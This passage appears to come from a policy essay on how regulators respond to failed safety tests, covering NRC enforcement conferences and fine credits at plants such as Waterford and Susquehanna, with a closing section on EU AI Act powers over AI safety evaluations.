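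Jonas Lundberg, Carl Rollenhagen and Erik Hollnagel made a related criticism in *What-You-Look-For-Is-What-You-Find* (2009), a study of eight Swedish manuals for accident investigators. Every manual contains assumptions about how accidents happen, and these affect which facts investigators collect. An investigator who thinks of accidents as a series of human errors will interview the technician and probably find an error, while one who thinks of them as management failures will ask for the minutes of budget meetings.

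The cases above give this some support. Prosecutors look for crimes such as fraud and negligence, and those are what they found at Boeing, BP and Takata. The NTSB called San Bruno an "organizational accident", citing the psychologist James Reason, who developed that idea. The board pointed out that some of the same deficiencies had contributed to PG&E accidents in 1981 and 2008, which is good evidence of a problem with the organization. But investigators with a different theory might have put more weight on the electrical work that raised the pressure on the day of the San Bruno accident.

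The engineer Nancy Leveson goes further in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011), arguing that many accidents in complex systems have no root cause because they result from interactions between parts that may each be working as designed. One of her examples is the Mars Polar Lander, which NASA lost in 1999. The most likely explanation is that its legs produced a brief signal when they unfolded, as engineers expected, and the software interpreted the signal as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still in the air. Neither the legs nor the software had broken. Leveson considers it largely arbitrary to pick one event as the root cause, and would ask why the system's designers and managers had not controlled this interaction.

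MCAS fits her description well. The software did what its designers had programmed it to do when the sensor reading was high, and the pilots' difficulties came from the combination of its actions and the other alarms. Testing the software and the sensor separately would not have revealed this.

The usual reply is that a regulator needs a cause someone can correct. It cannot order a company to repair "the interaction of many factors", or check that the company has done so. The US Department of Energy (DOE) promises its contractors incentives for "effective root cause analysis" and for correcting both a violation and the programme weaknesses behind it. The NRC checks such analyses. At V.C. Summer in 2026, after a later white finding about poor maintenance of an emergency pump, it reported that its inspectors had "selectively challenged" the company's account of the causes.

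This checking has limits. In October 2023, a year after the first generator finding, the NRC gave the plant a preliminary yellow grade for a problem with another generator, which it later reduced to white. Inspectors finished their review of the pump in early June 2026, but the plant then had another white finding involving much of the same equipment, the American Nuclear Society reported. These findings suggest that a company can satisfy inspectors about the cause of one fault without becoming much better at preventing others. They do not prove that the earlier analyses were wrong, because the failures were different.

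San Bruno best supports the reply. The disaster had many causes, but the lack of a pressure test was easy to identify and correct. Within nine months, California ordered operators to test or replace their old pipelines, without first settling what was wrong with PG&E's management, which took much longer. The Los Angeles Times' *California regulators fine PG&E a record $1.6 billion in San Bruno blast* (2015) reports that Picker still planned to open an investigation into the company's safety culture.

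The Takata case shows how focusing on a correctable cause can leave another in place. Takata's false test reports were a clear offence with an obvious remedy, but if NHTSA had only required honest reports, millions of cars would have kept inflators whose propellant deteriorated in the heat. In 2015, before Orbital ATK had finished investigating why the inflators ruptured, NHTSA also addressed the propellant by making Takata responsible for showing that the remaining inflators were safe.

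In the other two cases, the most useful corrections came from regulators rather than the prosecutions. Boeing redesigned MCAS because the FAA would not let the planes fly without changes, and offshore crews now have to do a negative pressure test because the government changed its rules. The prosecutions may have deterred other companies from deceiving regulators or ignoring test results, but they focused on what a few people did and could not correct the guidance or regulations those people worked under.

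Regulators are therefore right to look for causes that someone can correct, as long as they do not stop at the first one or consider only those they can punish. They find it hardest to examine their own rules. In each of the four cases, the regulator had exempted the product from a test, accepted a poor assumption, failed to require a test or closed an inquiry too soon. A company cannot correct any of these in its reply to a notice of violation. When regulators close a case, they should have to say whether their own rules would have required the missing test. In California, the commission would have had to admit that its rules had exempted the San Bruno pipeline from that test since 1961.

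## The meeting before a penalty is decided

A company usually knows more than its regulator about the equipment that failed and the test that missed the fault. The NRC therefore normally hears the company's account before deciding how to respond to a serious violation. It does this mainly through a predecisional enforcement conference, where its officials discuss the evidence with the company's managers.

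### How the conference works

The NRC typically offers a conference when it is considering escalated enforcement, which includes any reactor finding above green. The company can attend, reply in writing, or do both. If NRC staff think they already know enough, they tell the company and hold a conference only if it asks for one. Staff can also request a conference themselves, for example if they cannot tell whether someone acted wilfully. The NRC listed no change to conferences when it revised its policy in February 2026.

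The discussion covers the facts, the underlying causes, any missed opportunities, and the repairs the company has made or planned. In the case of the relief valve with the stiff seal, the company might produce evidence that the thawed valves never went into service. It would have to explain why nobody questioned the hour on the bench, and say whether the two valves that stuck in the cold trial should have led staff to the fault. NRC officials would also ask about every other valve of the same type.

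The conference is normally the last step in the NRC's fact-finding and the point at which the agency judges the company's corrective action. A company that has replaced all forty of a plant's seals by then should therefore do better than one that has replaced only one.

A conference is less formal than a trial. The NRC's *Upcoming Conferences* states that holding one does not mean the agency has found a violation. No independent judge presides, and the officials who listen to the company work for the agency that may penalize it. Under an older NRC policy, staff were to issue the order first in urgent cases and could hold a conference afterwards.

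Conferences usually take place at an NRC regional office, and the public can normally watch. The NRC closes a conference if the case is against an individual, or if the discussion would reveal classified information, trade secrets or other sensitive material.

### Regulatory conferences and mediation

For a reactor finding above green, the NRC holds a regulatory conference instead. The NRC's *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2025), a letter of 23 June about a failed relay at a Louisiana plant, gives typical terms. The company had 10 days to say whether it would attend a conference or reply in writing, and 40 days to do one or the other. If it did neither, it would lose its right to appeal against the finding's colour. The NRC intended to decide within 90 days.

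The letter also said that the conference would focus on the significance of the finding and "not necessarily" on its causes or the company's repairs. The colour reflects how much risk the fault added while it lasted, which a later repair cannot change. A company that wants a better colour therefore has to argue that the fault was less dangerous than the NRC thinks, or that it did not last as long.

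The NRC also offers mediation, in which a neutral person helps the agency and the company reach a settlement. It is available for cases of wrongdoing, such as retaliation against a worker, and for other cases with a severity level that could lead to a fine, but not for colour findings. The NRC can offer it before a conference, after a notice of violation or proposed fine, or when it imposes a fine. Either side can withdraw at any time. The talks are confidential, but the NRC normally publishes the settlement terms as a confirmatory order, which binds the company.

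The Quad Cities plant in Illinois settled through mediation in 2025. It faced six apparent violations over a wrongly positioned valve on the reactor vessel. After a two-day session in June, the plant agreed to wide-ranging corrective actions, and the NRC issued the order in July, according to the agency's *2025 Reactor Actions*. In return, the NRC did not cite the plant for any of the six or fine it. The NRC said in July 2026 that it enters mediation partly to get more comprehensive repairs than it would expect from ordinary enforcement.

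### The diesel generator at Waterford

In October 2024, a loose screw disabled an emergency diesel generator at Waterford, a nuclear plant that Entergy operates in Killona, Louisiana. A relay on the same generator failed in December. The NRC held a conference about the screw and published the reasons for its decision.

In January 2024, workers replaced the generator's speed governor. The generator then started and stopped repeatedly without failing. On 9 October, it shut down 2 hours and 47 minutes into a 24-hour test run. A screw had worked its way out of the linkage between the governor and the engine's fuel supply. The work instructions did not include checks that the connections were tight or that the parts moved freely.

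On 9 April 2025 the NRC issued a preliminary white finding. The conference took place on 21 May in Arlington, Texas, and online, and was scheduled for three hours. The NRC's *Public Meeting Schedule* (2025) lists participants including Waterford's site vice president and the head of the NRC's regional office, who later signed the decision.

Entergy accepted that it had violated the rules. It disputed only how long the generator had been unable to run for the 24 hours required in an emergency. Entergy estimated 3.53 days, which would have meant much less added risk.

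Tightening a screw stretches it slightly, and the resulting tension, called preload, stops it from turning. Entergy argued that a lever had struck the joint each time the engine shut down, and that each blow had reduced the preload a little. By its account, the last of the preload was lost when the engine shut down on 7 October, and vibration shook the screw out two days later. Entergy had hired a laboratory to reproduce this on a test rig. Entergy showed the NRC videos of two trials in which a screw with no preload came out completely, one in about 10 minutes and the other in about 42.

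The NRC called this explanation plausible but not necessarily the most likely one in its decision of 5 June, *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2025). The rig did not reproduce the whole linkage, and the laboratory had run about a dozen trials. In all but two, the screw was still in place when the testers stopped. This was a serious weakness, because a loose screw that can stay in place through hours of vibration might also have stayed in place during the generator's earlier runs. The screw could then have lost its preload long before 7 October, and the generator could have been unreliable for months.

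Under its usual rule, the NRC could have assumed that the failure had lasted for half the time from January to October. But the generator had completed 24 hours of running in that period, so the NRC counted only the time from the end of those 24 hours until the repair. The finding stayed white. The NRC had also considered proposed updates to the plant's risk model and decided they would not bring the finding below that level.

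Entergy's *Reply to a Notice of Violation, EAF-RIV-2025-0090* (2025) called the NRC's choice of period "overly conservative and arbitrary". NRC guidance requires only reasonable assurance that equipment will work, and the company thought the agency was in effect demanding certainty. Entergy added that in several of the trials the laboratory had stopped early "for efficiency", the screw had come out by half to three quarters of its threaded length within an hour.

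Entergy was right about the general standard, but two completed trials out of twelve give little reason to be confident that the generator would have run for a full day on 6 October. The company was using a test to defend itself against a finding about poor maintenance, and it had stopped most of the trials too early to show whether the generator could run that long. Letting them continue might have strengthened the company's case considerably, or shown that it was wrong.

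By September, Entergy's own analysis put the failure period at 94 days plus a day for the repair, about 27 times its figure at the conference. NRC inspectors agreed with the new figure (NRC, *Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3*, 2026). Entergy may have changed its mind, or it may have adopted the NRC's approach because the extra oversight could not end until the inspectors accepted its analysis.

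The same analysis also found that after an earlier governor replacement in 2014, engineers had written on the work order that the instructions should include a thread-locking compound and the manufacturer's tightening values. Nobody added these to the instructions that workers used in 2024. This omission explains the failure better than the argument about dates does, but the NRC did not mention it in its decision letter after the conference.

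### Meetings at other agencies

Other US agencies also meet companies informally, but some do so only after they have named a penalty.

| Agency | When the meeting takes place | What the company can try to change |
|---|---|---|
| NRC | Before the decision | The violation, its severity and the sanction |
| Department of Energy | After an investigation, before a notice of violation | The facts, the seriousness of the case and the response |
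| FAA | After the agency proposes a penalty | The amount, or whether the case goes ahead |
| OSHA | After a citation | The class of violation, the fine and the deadline for repairs |
| FDA | Before it refers a case for prosecution | Whether it makes the referral |

The Energy Department enforces safety rules at the nuclear sites that contractors run for it. EFCOG, a group of these contractors, advises its members to come to the conference ready to correct the facts, explain their repairs and discuss how serious the violation was. As at the NRC, a contractor has good reason to start repairs before the meeting. The conferences are closed to the public, which may make managers more candid. The department's enforcement director decides whether to hold a conference, so a contractor would be unwise to save its best evidence for one.

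The FAA often asks a company for its explanation during an investigation. The informal conference comes later, after the FAA has proposed a penalty, when the company can ask to meet an FAA lawyer. Because the company already knows the proposed amount, it has a reason to treat the meeting as a negotiation over money, though it can still offer its repairs as grounds for a lower penalty. In large cases, such as Boeing's, the FAA may already have announced the amount to the press, so the company has suffered much of the bad publicity before the meeting.

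An OSHA citation comes with a fine and a deadline for correcting the hazard. The employer has 15 working days to contest the citation and can meet with the local OSHA director during that time. If the employer contests in good faith, it generally does not have to correct the disputed hazard until the case is over. OSHA therefore has a reason to offer a smaller fine in return for quick repairs. Such a deal can protect workers sooner, but an employer that expects one has a reason to delay repairs.

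The FDA's meeting is the least likely to reveal why a test failed. The law requires the agency to let people present their views before it refers them for prosecution, though courts have allowed prosecutions without this step. People who might go to prison have a strong reason to say little, because prosecutors could use their explanation against them. The meeting may save an innocent manager from a criminal case, but an engineer who misread a contamination test will probably not explain how it happened.

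The NRC's practice of meeting with companies before it decides a penalty gives them the best reason to repair faults early, because repairs can still influence the whole decision. It works less well for colour findings, where repairs have little effect.

### What the meetings change

The NRC's published totals do not show how often a conference lowers a finding. The agency issued 71 escalated enforcement actions in 2025 and 73 in 2024, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026). A finding lowered to green after a conference is no longer an escalated action, so it would not appear in those figures.

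In many individual cases, the NRC kept its preliminary grade. Besides the finding about the loose screw, Waterford received a white finding in 2014, unchanged from the preliminary grade, for an inadequate programme for testing part of another diesel generator (the NRC's *Final Significance Determination of White Finding and Notice of Violation* (2014)). It received a third white finding after a 2022 conference about a badly calibrated radiation monitor, as L'Observateur's *NRC Finalizes White Finding at the Waterford Nuclear Power Plant* (2022) reported. At V.C. Summer in 2026, the company argued in writing for green but still received white, according to the American Nuclear Society. The NRC also kept the red finding at Browns Ferry after a conference.

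Other cases ended better for the company. By January 2024, the NRC had lowered its preliminary yellow finding for V.C. Summer's diesel generator to white (Nuclear News' *Summer’s inoperable diesel leads to NRC safety finding* (2024)). At Watts Bar, the NRC cited only five of the twelve apparent violations it had discussed with TVA. Cases that end in a penalty are easier to find than those that end without one, so the few cases here may exaggerate how often the NRC stands by its first view.

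Waterford's failed relay may be one of the less visible cases. The NRC's preliminary grade was white, but neither its list of reactor cases for 2025 nor its *Annual Assessment Letter for Waterford Steam Electric Station, Unit 3* (2026) includes a white finding for the relay. The agency may have lowered the grade to green, or it may have missed its 90-day target, which fell shortly before a six-week government shutdown.

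Conferences seem to help regulators understand the facts better. After meeting TVA about the stuck valve at Browns Ferry, NRC staff made their risk estimate more realistic, although the finding's colour-coded severity rating did not change. Hearing from the company before deciding is also fairer, since a finding brings extra inspections and bad publicity even when it carries no fine.

There is less evidence that conferences lead to earlier repairs. Entergy repaired the generator in October 2024, seven months before its conference, because a plant needs its emergency generators. An upcoming conference probably matters more for slower work that a company might otherwise put off, such as rewriting procedures or checking similar equipment.

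The meeting adds less delay than the investigation before it, which weakens the objection that it slows decisions. At Waterford, the preliminary finding came six months after the failure, and the final decision came only eight weeks later. At Watts Bar, more than four years passed before the NRC told TVA about the apparent violations, and the conference followed within about four months. An agency that wanted faster decisions would save much more time by shortening its investigations than by skipping the meeting.

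Critics of bargaining have a stronger case against mediation. Quad Cities avoided six possible citations by promising repairs, some of which the NRC might have required anyway. The NRC can reply that it got broader repairs than a notice of violation would have produced. Outsiders can read the plant's promises, but because the talks are confidential, they cannot tell what the NRC gave up in return. The agency could make these settlements easier to judge by publishing, with each order, the severity levels and fine it would otherwise have proposed.

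Companies can also have more expertise than the regulator. Entergy paid a laboratory to build a rig and film the results, while the NRC's decision letter mentions no experiments of its own. The agency's staff knew enough to ask about the other ten trials, but a regulator with fewer specialists might have accepted two convincing videos. In other cases, the NRC has more expertise. A small firm that uses a single radioactive source to inspect welds is unlikely to have a risk analyst and may struggle to challenge the agency's calculations.

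People who live near a plant have almost no part in the process, though they bear some of the risk. The NRC historically closed its conferences to the public, but in 1992 it began opening about a quarter of them as an experiment (NRC). By the end of June 1996, members of the public had attended only 40 of 113 open conferences, usually in groups of three or fewer (NRC). People can now follow some conferences online, so audiences may be larger. People following the Waterford conference could ask NRC staff questions after the main discussion, but the NRC (2025) said it was not seeking comments on its decision.

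Regulators can give outsiders a larger role without turning the meeting into a trial. OSHA can let affected workers join the informal conference. The NRC's older policy let an employee who complained of retaliation comment on the company's presentation, and then let the company respond. The NRC could also accept written comments on a company's technical evidence during the week after each open conference. It took 15 days to decide on Waterford, so a week for comments need not have delayed the decision. An outside engineer might have asked why the laboratory stopped ten of its twelve trials.

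## How penalties reward or punish a company's own testing

A company that tests thoroughly will find more of its own violations than one that barely tests. If the NRC fined every violation at the same rate, the careful company could pay more. The NRC therefore reduces or cancels a fine when the company found the fault itself and repaired it well. It decides after hearing the company's account, usually at a conference.

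### The four decisions

NRC staff consider a fine for any violation of severity level I, II or III. They start from a base amount that depends on the severity level and the type of company, then make four decisions set out in the August 2025 edition of the NRC's policy.

1. Has the company had another escalated enforcement action in the past two years, or in the period between its last two inspections if that is longer?
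2. Does the company deserve credit for identifying the violation?
3. Was its corrective action prompt and comprehensive?
4. Do the circumstances justify a higher or lower fine than the first three answers would give?

Staff skip the second question if the violation is level III and not wilful, and the company has no recent escalated action. The process therefore has six paths to three normal results.

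| Type of case | Credit for identification | Credit for corrective action | Normal fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| First non-wilful level III | Not considered | Yes | None |
| First non-wilful level III | Not considered | No | Base amount |
| Any other level I, II or III | Yes | Yes | None |
| Any other level I, II or III | Yes | No | Base amount |
| Any other level I, II or III | No | Yes | Base amount |
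| Any other level I, II or III | No | No | Twice the base amount |

In the last four rows, each credit that the NRC refuses adds one base amount to the company's fine. Poor corrective action always leads to a fine, no matter how the fault was found.

The February 2026 revision kept this approach but clarified how staff apply the two credits, according to the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Policy Revisions*. It also changed the base amount from the one in force when the violation occurred, which the 2025 edition required, to the one in force when staff assess the fine. A company whose tests miss a fault for years will therefore pay at the current rate.

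A company's own testing doesn't affect its fine for a first level III violation. Testing affects the fine only if the company has had another serious violation recently or the new violation is more serious than level III.

If the NRC has approved a company's corrective action programme, the company can normally avoid a formal notice for a level IV violation even when inspectors found the problem. Other companies normally have to find the problem themselves to avoid a notice. They may still get one if an event made the cause obvious or if they had missed an earlier chance to prevent the event.

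### Credit for finding the fault

When staff do consider identification, the answer depends on how the fault came to light.

- **The company finds it before it causes an event.** The company normally gets credit, even if it missed earlier chances. *A technician overlooks the stiff seal in three monthly tests and notices it in the fourth.*
- **An event reveals it.** Staff consider how easy the fault was to discover, whether the company was looking for it, how hard the company worked to find the cause, and whether it had missed earlier chances. If the event happened during a test meant to find such faults, the company normally gets credit. *The valve sticks during a cold trial and floods a test bay.*
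- **An NRC inspector finds it.** Staff ask whether the company should reasonably have found it sooner. If not, they treat the fault as though the company had found it. *The inspector sees a valve in the wrong position while walking through the plant, so the company probably gets no credit.*
- **Both play a part.** Staff ask whether the company would have found the fault without the NRC. They consider how specific the inspectors' concern was and whether the company had dismissed it. *An inspector asks about cold weather, and the company then tests every valve and finds six that stick.*

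The first rule lets a plant get the credit even after it has missed the fault three times. If those failures ruled out the credit, the plant would have less reason to run a fourth test. The failures do count against it if the valve sticks in service before anyone notices the fault, so the rule rewards the plant for continuing to test.

Missed opportunities include earlier tests and audits, warnings from the NRC or the industry, and similar faults at another plant with the same owner. Staff generally look back about two years. They do not normally count a warning against a company that considered it properly and took reasonable action in a reasonable time. So an engineer who investigates two sticking valves and reaches the wrong conclusion is in a better position than one who blames ice without checking.

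To earn credit, the company must recognize that there is a problem and that it needs correcting, so having the evidence on file is not enough. TVA, for example, had for two years held a recording that might have revealed the loose disc at Browns Ferry, but nobody there had realized what it meant. The company must also tell the NRC what it did to find the fault, because staff will not look for reasons to give credit. Good test records can therefore save a company money even when the result is bad.

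### Credit for fixing it

Staff judge corrective action by how quickly the company acted, how well it analysed the cause, and how widely it applied the repair. For the stuck valve, the company must make the plant safe at once. If it leaves the valve in service for a month, its response will not count as prompt, however good the later repairs are. It must then correct whatever allowed the fault, such as a test procedure that lets technicians thaw the valve, and check any other plants it owns that could have the same problem.

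Whether a company gets the credit normally depends on whether the NRC had to push it into doing enough. If officials at the conference have to point out that thirty-nine other valves need checking, the company will probably lose the credit. It need not lose the credit over minor unfinished work. Improvements made after an informal talk with inspectors normally shouldn't count against it either, which is sensible because companies would otherwise have a reason to avoid such talks.

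A company can still get credit for corrective action that turns out not to work. Staff usually decide on the credit within months of the violation, when they can see what the company has repaired or promised but not whether the repairs will work.

### Discretion and daily penalties

The fourth decision lets staff depart from the table. They can fine a company that would normally pay nothing, or lower a fine that seems too harsh. This makes the procedure less predictable, but a formula with three results cannot cover every case.

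Staff can also fine a company for each day that a violation continues, if the violation is at least level III and the company knew about it and had a clear opportunity to prevent, identify and correct it, but failed to. They consider, among other things, the harm, how long the violation lasted, and how far managers were to blame. Staff set the first day's fine under the normal procedure, then add an amount for some or all of the remaining days. They must consult the commissioners before imposing daily fines.

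The legal maximum for an NRC fine is $372,240 per violation per day. In January 2025 it rose from $362,814, according to *Nuclear Screw-Ups Now Cost $372K Per Day* by PRIA, a website that summarizes federal rules. The NRC has decided not to raise it for inflation in 2026, according to PRIA's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). A 20-day violation could in theory lead to a fine of more than $7.4 million.

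Daily penalties depend on what the company knew, so a plant that ignores a stuck valve for two days risks them, while one that fails to notice it for a year probably does not. This is a fair way to judge blame, but it could discourage a badly run company from looking for faults, because finding one and then doing nothing exposes it to a much larger fine.

### How much the credits are worth

In mid-1996 the base amounts for a reactor were $80,000 for a level II violation and $50,000 for a level III. By 2020 they had tripled to $240,000 and $150,000. If they have kept pace with the legal maximum since then, they are now roughly $295,000 and $185,000. Smaller operations generally have lower base amounts, because the NRC considers the possible harm first and the company's ability to pay second.

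These are small sums for the owner of a reactor. A 1,000-megawatt plant that sells its electricity at $40 per megawatt-hour takes in $960,000 a day, so it would take in enough to pay the maximum fine for a one-day violation in a little over nine hours.

If a plant with a recent serious violation runs an extra test and finds a level III fault, identification credit saves it about $185,000. But if the fault had only a one-in-five chance of being discovered otherwise, the credit is worth about $37,000 on average. That might pay for a few days of an engineer's time and some laboratory work, but it would not justify shutting down the reactor for a day. The plant has much stronger reasons to test, such as avoiding an accident, a long shutdown or extra inspections.

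The legal maximum also weakens the incentive to keep credits when a violation is more serious. Twice the base amount for a level II violation would be about $590,000, but the NRC cannot charge more than $372,240 per violation per day. A company that has already lost one credit therefore risks only about $77,000 more by losing the second, compared with the full $185,000 at level III.

For lost radioactive sources, the NRC links the fine to what a company might save by breaking the rules. *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) records the Commission's decision to let a senior official update the base amounts for certain losses to three times the average cost of proper disposal. This keeps companies from saving money by losing a source instead of disposing of it properly. The normal calculation for a skipped test does not consider how much the company saved by skipping it. Including those savings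 would make the fine a better deterrent, although staff would have to estimate the cost of a test that never took place.

### The missing breaker at Susquehanna

In the summer of 1996, an emergency generator at the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania was out of order for 20 days while staff signed off three checks that should have revealed the fault. The NRC's decision a year later shows how the credits work and how the agency can use its discretion to cancel them.

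Pennsylvania Power & Light, which ran the plant's two reactors, had five diesel generators and needed four ready whenever the reactors were running. On 14 June an operator connected the spare, generator E, so that generator D could undergo maintenance. He was supposed to move one circuit breaker but removed another by mistake. The breaker he removed would have powered E's fuel pump and ventilation if the plant lost outside electricity.

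The operator expected to find the breaker disconnected and switched off, but the one in front of him was connected and live. He told the control room. Staff there assumed someone had left it that way after a recent test, and nobody went to look. Generator E then passed its operability test. Its fuel pump and ventilation normally ran on outside power, so the test could not show that their emergency supply was missing.

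The plant also required a weekly check that the breaker was in place. Three operators signed for this check on 20 June, 27 June and 3 July, although the breaker was missing. According to the NRC (1996), one of them completed the check and his other rounds in the building in less than two minutes. Fifteen operators made rounds there during the 20 days without recognizing that the indicator lights on the electrical panel were wrong. One noticed on 3 July that they looked odd but did not report it until the following evening. The company then discovered the mistake. The plant's licence allowed it to run without the generator for only 72 hours.

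In an accident combined with a loss of outside power, generator E would have started normally and then overheated after about 45 minutes. The company argued that this left enough time, because an operator could fix the breaker in about 15 minutes once someone had identified the problem. NRC inspectors disagreed. The operator would have been moving heavy equipment in a dark, noisy room at perhaps 43°C, with the same training that had failed to prevent the mistake. Until the generator failed, control room staff would have had little reason to suspect a problem.

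The company's own investigation uncovered a much larger problem. Operators had to test an alarm panel twice on every shift, and the plant's computer recorded each test. Investigators compared the computer's records with the operators' paperwork and found that eleven operators had routinely signed for tests they had not done, and seven others had missed at least one. The NRC later put the total at about 157 tests in six months. Shift supervisors had also signed for at least 22 inspection tours without leaving the control room.

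In June 1997 the NRC proposed fines of $210,000. Its letter explaining the decision, *EA-96-270, EA-96-347, EA-97-054* (1997), relies on the 1996 inspection of generator E. The letter also covers a separate violation, in which the company opened a valve and disabled it for 24 hours during maintenance. The valve was supposed to seal a pipe through the reactor's containment.

| | Generator and false records | Containment valve |
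|---|---|---|
| Severity | Level II problem | Level III violation |
| Base amount | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| Recent escalated action | Makes no difference at level II | Yes |
| Credit for identification | Normally yes, as the company found most of the faults | No, as the NRC found the violation |
| Credit for corrective action | Normally yes | Yes |
| Normal fine | None | $50,000 |
| Discretion | Raised to twice the base amount | Not used |
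| Proposed fine | $160,000 | $50,000 |

The earlier escalated action, which was unrelated to valves, was a $100,000 fine that the NRC proposed in February 1996 because the company had discriminated against an employee who engaged in legally protected activities. Without that case, the valve violation would have been a first level III violation, and the company would have paid nothing for it.

Under the normal procedure, the company would have paid $50,000 for misinterpreting a rule about one valve and nothing for at least 157 false records and a generator that could not perform its function. NRC officials used their discretion to avoid this result. They cited the number of employees involved, the extent of the false records and management's failures. They also noted that the NRC had warned plants about similar conduct in 1992 and 1993, and that the company's response had not prevented it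 at Susquehanna.

A fine was justified because the problem involved more than half of the plant's operators and some of their supervisors. But $160,000 was exactly what the company would have paid if it had found nothing and corrected nothing. Its investigators had compared six months of computer records with paperwork, and much of what they found became a reason to raise the fine. A plant manager who read the letter might have concluded that a narrower investigation would have been cheaper. A fine of $80,000 would have reflected how serious the case was and still left the company better off for having investigated.

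The NRC proposed another fine, of $55,000, in January 1998 after an inspection at Susquehanna the previous summer. *EA-97-472* (1998) concerned the setup of a different emergency generator, and in its *Notification of Significant Enforcement Action* (1998) the NRC blamed the company for failing to control the position of the generators' governor controls. The inspection began only eleven days after the earlier letter, so its findings are little evidence of whether the $210,000 fine worked. They do raise doubts about the credit for corrective action, because the NRC had judged the company's earlier repairs prompt and comprehensive, but those repairs had not given the company reliable control over how staff set up its generators.

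### Do sanctions make workplaces safer?

Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that researchers cannot easily tell whether fines prevent them. Workplace injuries are much more common, and two studies of them provide better evidence.

David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson studied inspections by California's workplace safety agency in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). Inspectors usually go where they expect trouble, which can make inspected workplaces look worse than others, but the agency had chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that the agency could have chosen but did not. Inspections reduced injuries by 9.4 percent and the cost of injury claims by 26 percent, with no detectable effect on jobs, sales or the survival of the businesses.

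This is strong evidence that inspections can prevent injuries, but it does not isolate the effect of fines. An inspected workplace might also get advice, a deadline for repairs, or a reminder that someone is watching.

*Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) examined the effect of publicizing penalties. From 2009, OSHA generally issued a press release when an employer's penalties exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Employers just above and just below the cutoff probably had similar safety records, so Johnson could compare what happened near each. After a press release, inspectors found 73 percent fewer violations at other workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. Injuries also fell. Johnson estimated that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

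The publicity had this effect on employers who had paid nothing, which suggests that a regulator can have a large effect with a modest fine by announcing it. The NRC announced the Susquehanna fine in a press release three days after its letter (NRC 1997). However, Johnson studied violations that inspectors had found, and publicizing faults that a company found and reported itself might make other companies less willing to report their own.

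The FAA has gone further than the NRC in rewarding cooperation. In 2015 it began resolving more unintentional violations through training and better procedures instead of penalties, hoping airlines and pilots would share more information about mistakes. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Aviation Safety* (2020) that the FAA had not evaluated whether the new approach was working or made any office responsible for overseeing it across the agency. The FAA agreed to do both, as the GAO recommended.

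The evidence therefore supports inspections and publicity more strongly than large fines. None of these studies tested whether identification credit makes companies search harder for their own faults, which is the main reason for offering it. The NRC could learn something about this by publishing each year how many serious violations companies found themselves and which kind of test revealed them.

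### What enforcement counts measure

The NRC took 73 escalated enforcement actions in 2024 and 71 in 2025, a drop too small to show that nuclear sites became safer. If such actions occurred independently and at a constant average rate, the yearly total would typically vary by eight or nine by chance.

The total also depends on what the NRC counts. According to the NRC's *Issued Significant Enforcement Actions*, escalated actions include orders and notices to individuals as well as serious violations by companies. The total can fall because companies behave better, but also because inspectors visit less often, the NRC raises its thresholds, or investigations take longer. At Watts Bar, for example, the NRC did not propose a fine until 2020 for violations that occurred in 2015.

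In 2025, 56 of the 71 actions were notices of violation without a fine, and 12 were notices with one. Companies often do not have to find their own violations to avoid a fine. A company can avoid one for a first level III violation that NRC inspectors found, and reactor findings graded by colour do not normally carry fines. The large share without fines therefore does not show that most companies find and correct violations themselves, although Morgan Lewis reported that the NRC regards it as a good sign for that reason.

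The proposed fines for the whole year totalled $203,400, an average of about $17,000 for each of the 12 cases, none of which involved a reactor. The two fines proposed for Susquehanna in June 1997 totalled $210,000, before adjusting for almost three decades of inflation. Reactors may have become safer since then, but the main reason for the difference is probably that the NRC now grades most reactor violations by colour and responds with extra inspections.

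## What authorities can do when an AI safety evaluation fails

A nuclear plant that runs a bad test has often broken a rule that dates from 1970. The laws on testing AI models are much newer. California's took effect in January 2026, the European Union could not enforce its law until August, and New York's applies from January 2027. These laws give authorities some of the NRC's tools but leave developers much more freedom to decide what counts as a good test.

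### What the EU requires

The EU's AI Act places its strictest safety duties on developers of "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A general-purpose model can do many tasks, such as writing, coding and answering questions. The law presumes that a model poses systemic risk if training it took more than 10²⁵ calculations, which only very large models reach.

The main provision, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 55*, requires developers to evaluate these models with standardized methods that reflect the state of the art. These include adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave. Developers must also assess and reduce the risks of developing, selling or using the model. They must report serious incidents without undue delay to the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive.

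The Act gives no score at which a model becomes too dangerous to release, so officials cannot compare an evaluation result with a legal threshold the way a reactor inspector can compare a pump's flow with a figure in the design documents. The phrase "state of the art" also means the duty changes as methods improve, so a developer could fall short by repeating last year's tests.

Companies that sign the Act's voluntary code of practice agree to define levels of risk in advance and to say what they will do when a model reaches one. The code also sets deadlines for first reporting an incident: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, have signed, according to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic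 e OpenAI*. Meta declined to sign in July 2025, so it never agreed to those deadlines, though it still has to comply with the Act.

### From a question to a recall

The AI Office normally starts informally. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with developers as the office's first tool of choice. The office held these talks for a year before it could punish anyone, and since 2 August 2026 it has been able to use formal powers when they are not enough.

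*Article 91* of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission demand a developer's test records and any other information it needs to judge whether the developer complied with the Act. The request must state its legal basis, its purpose and a deadline, and warn of the fines for an incorrect, incomplete or misleading answer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's demand for information works in much the same way.

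If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92, after consulting a board of representatives from the member states. It can also do this to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after its panel of scientists raises an alert. The Commission may appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation.

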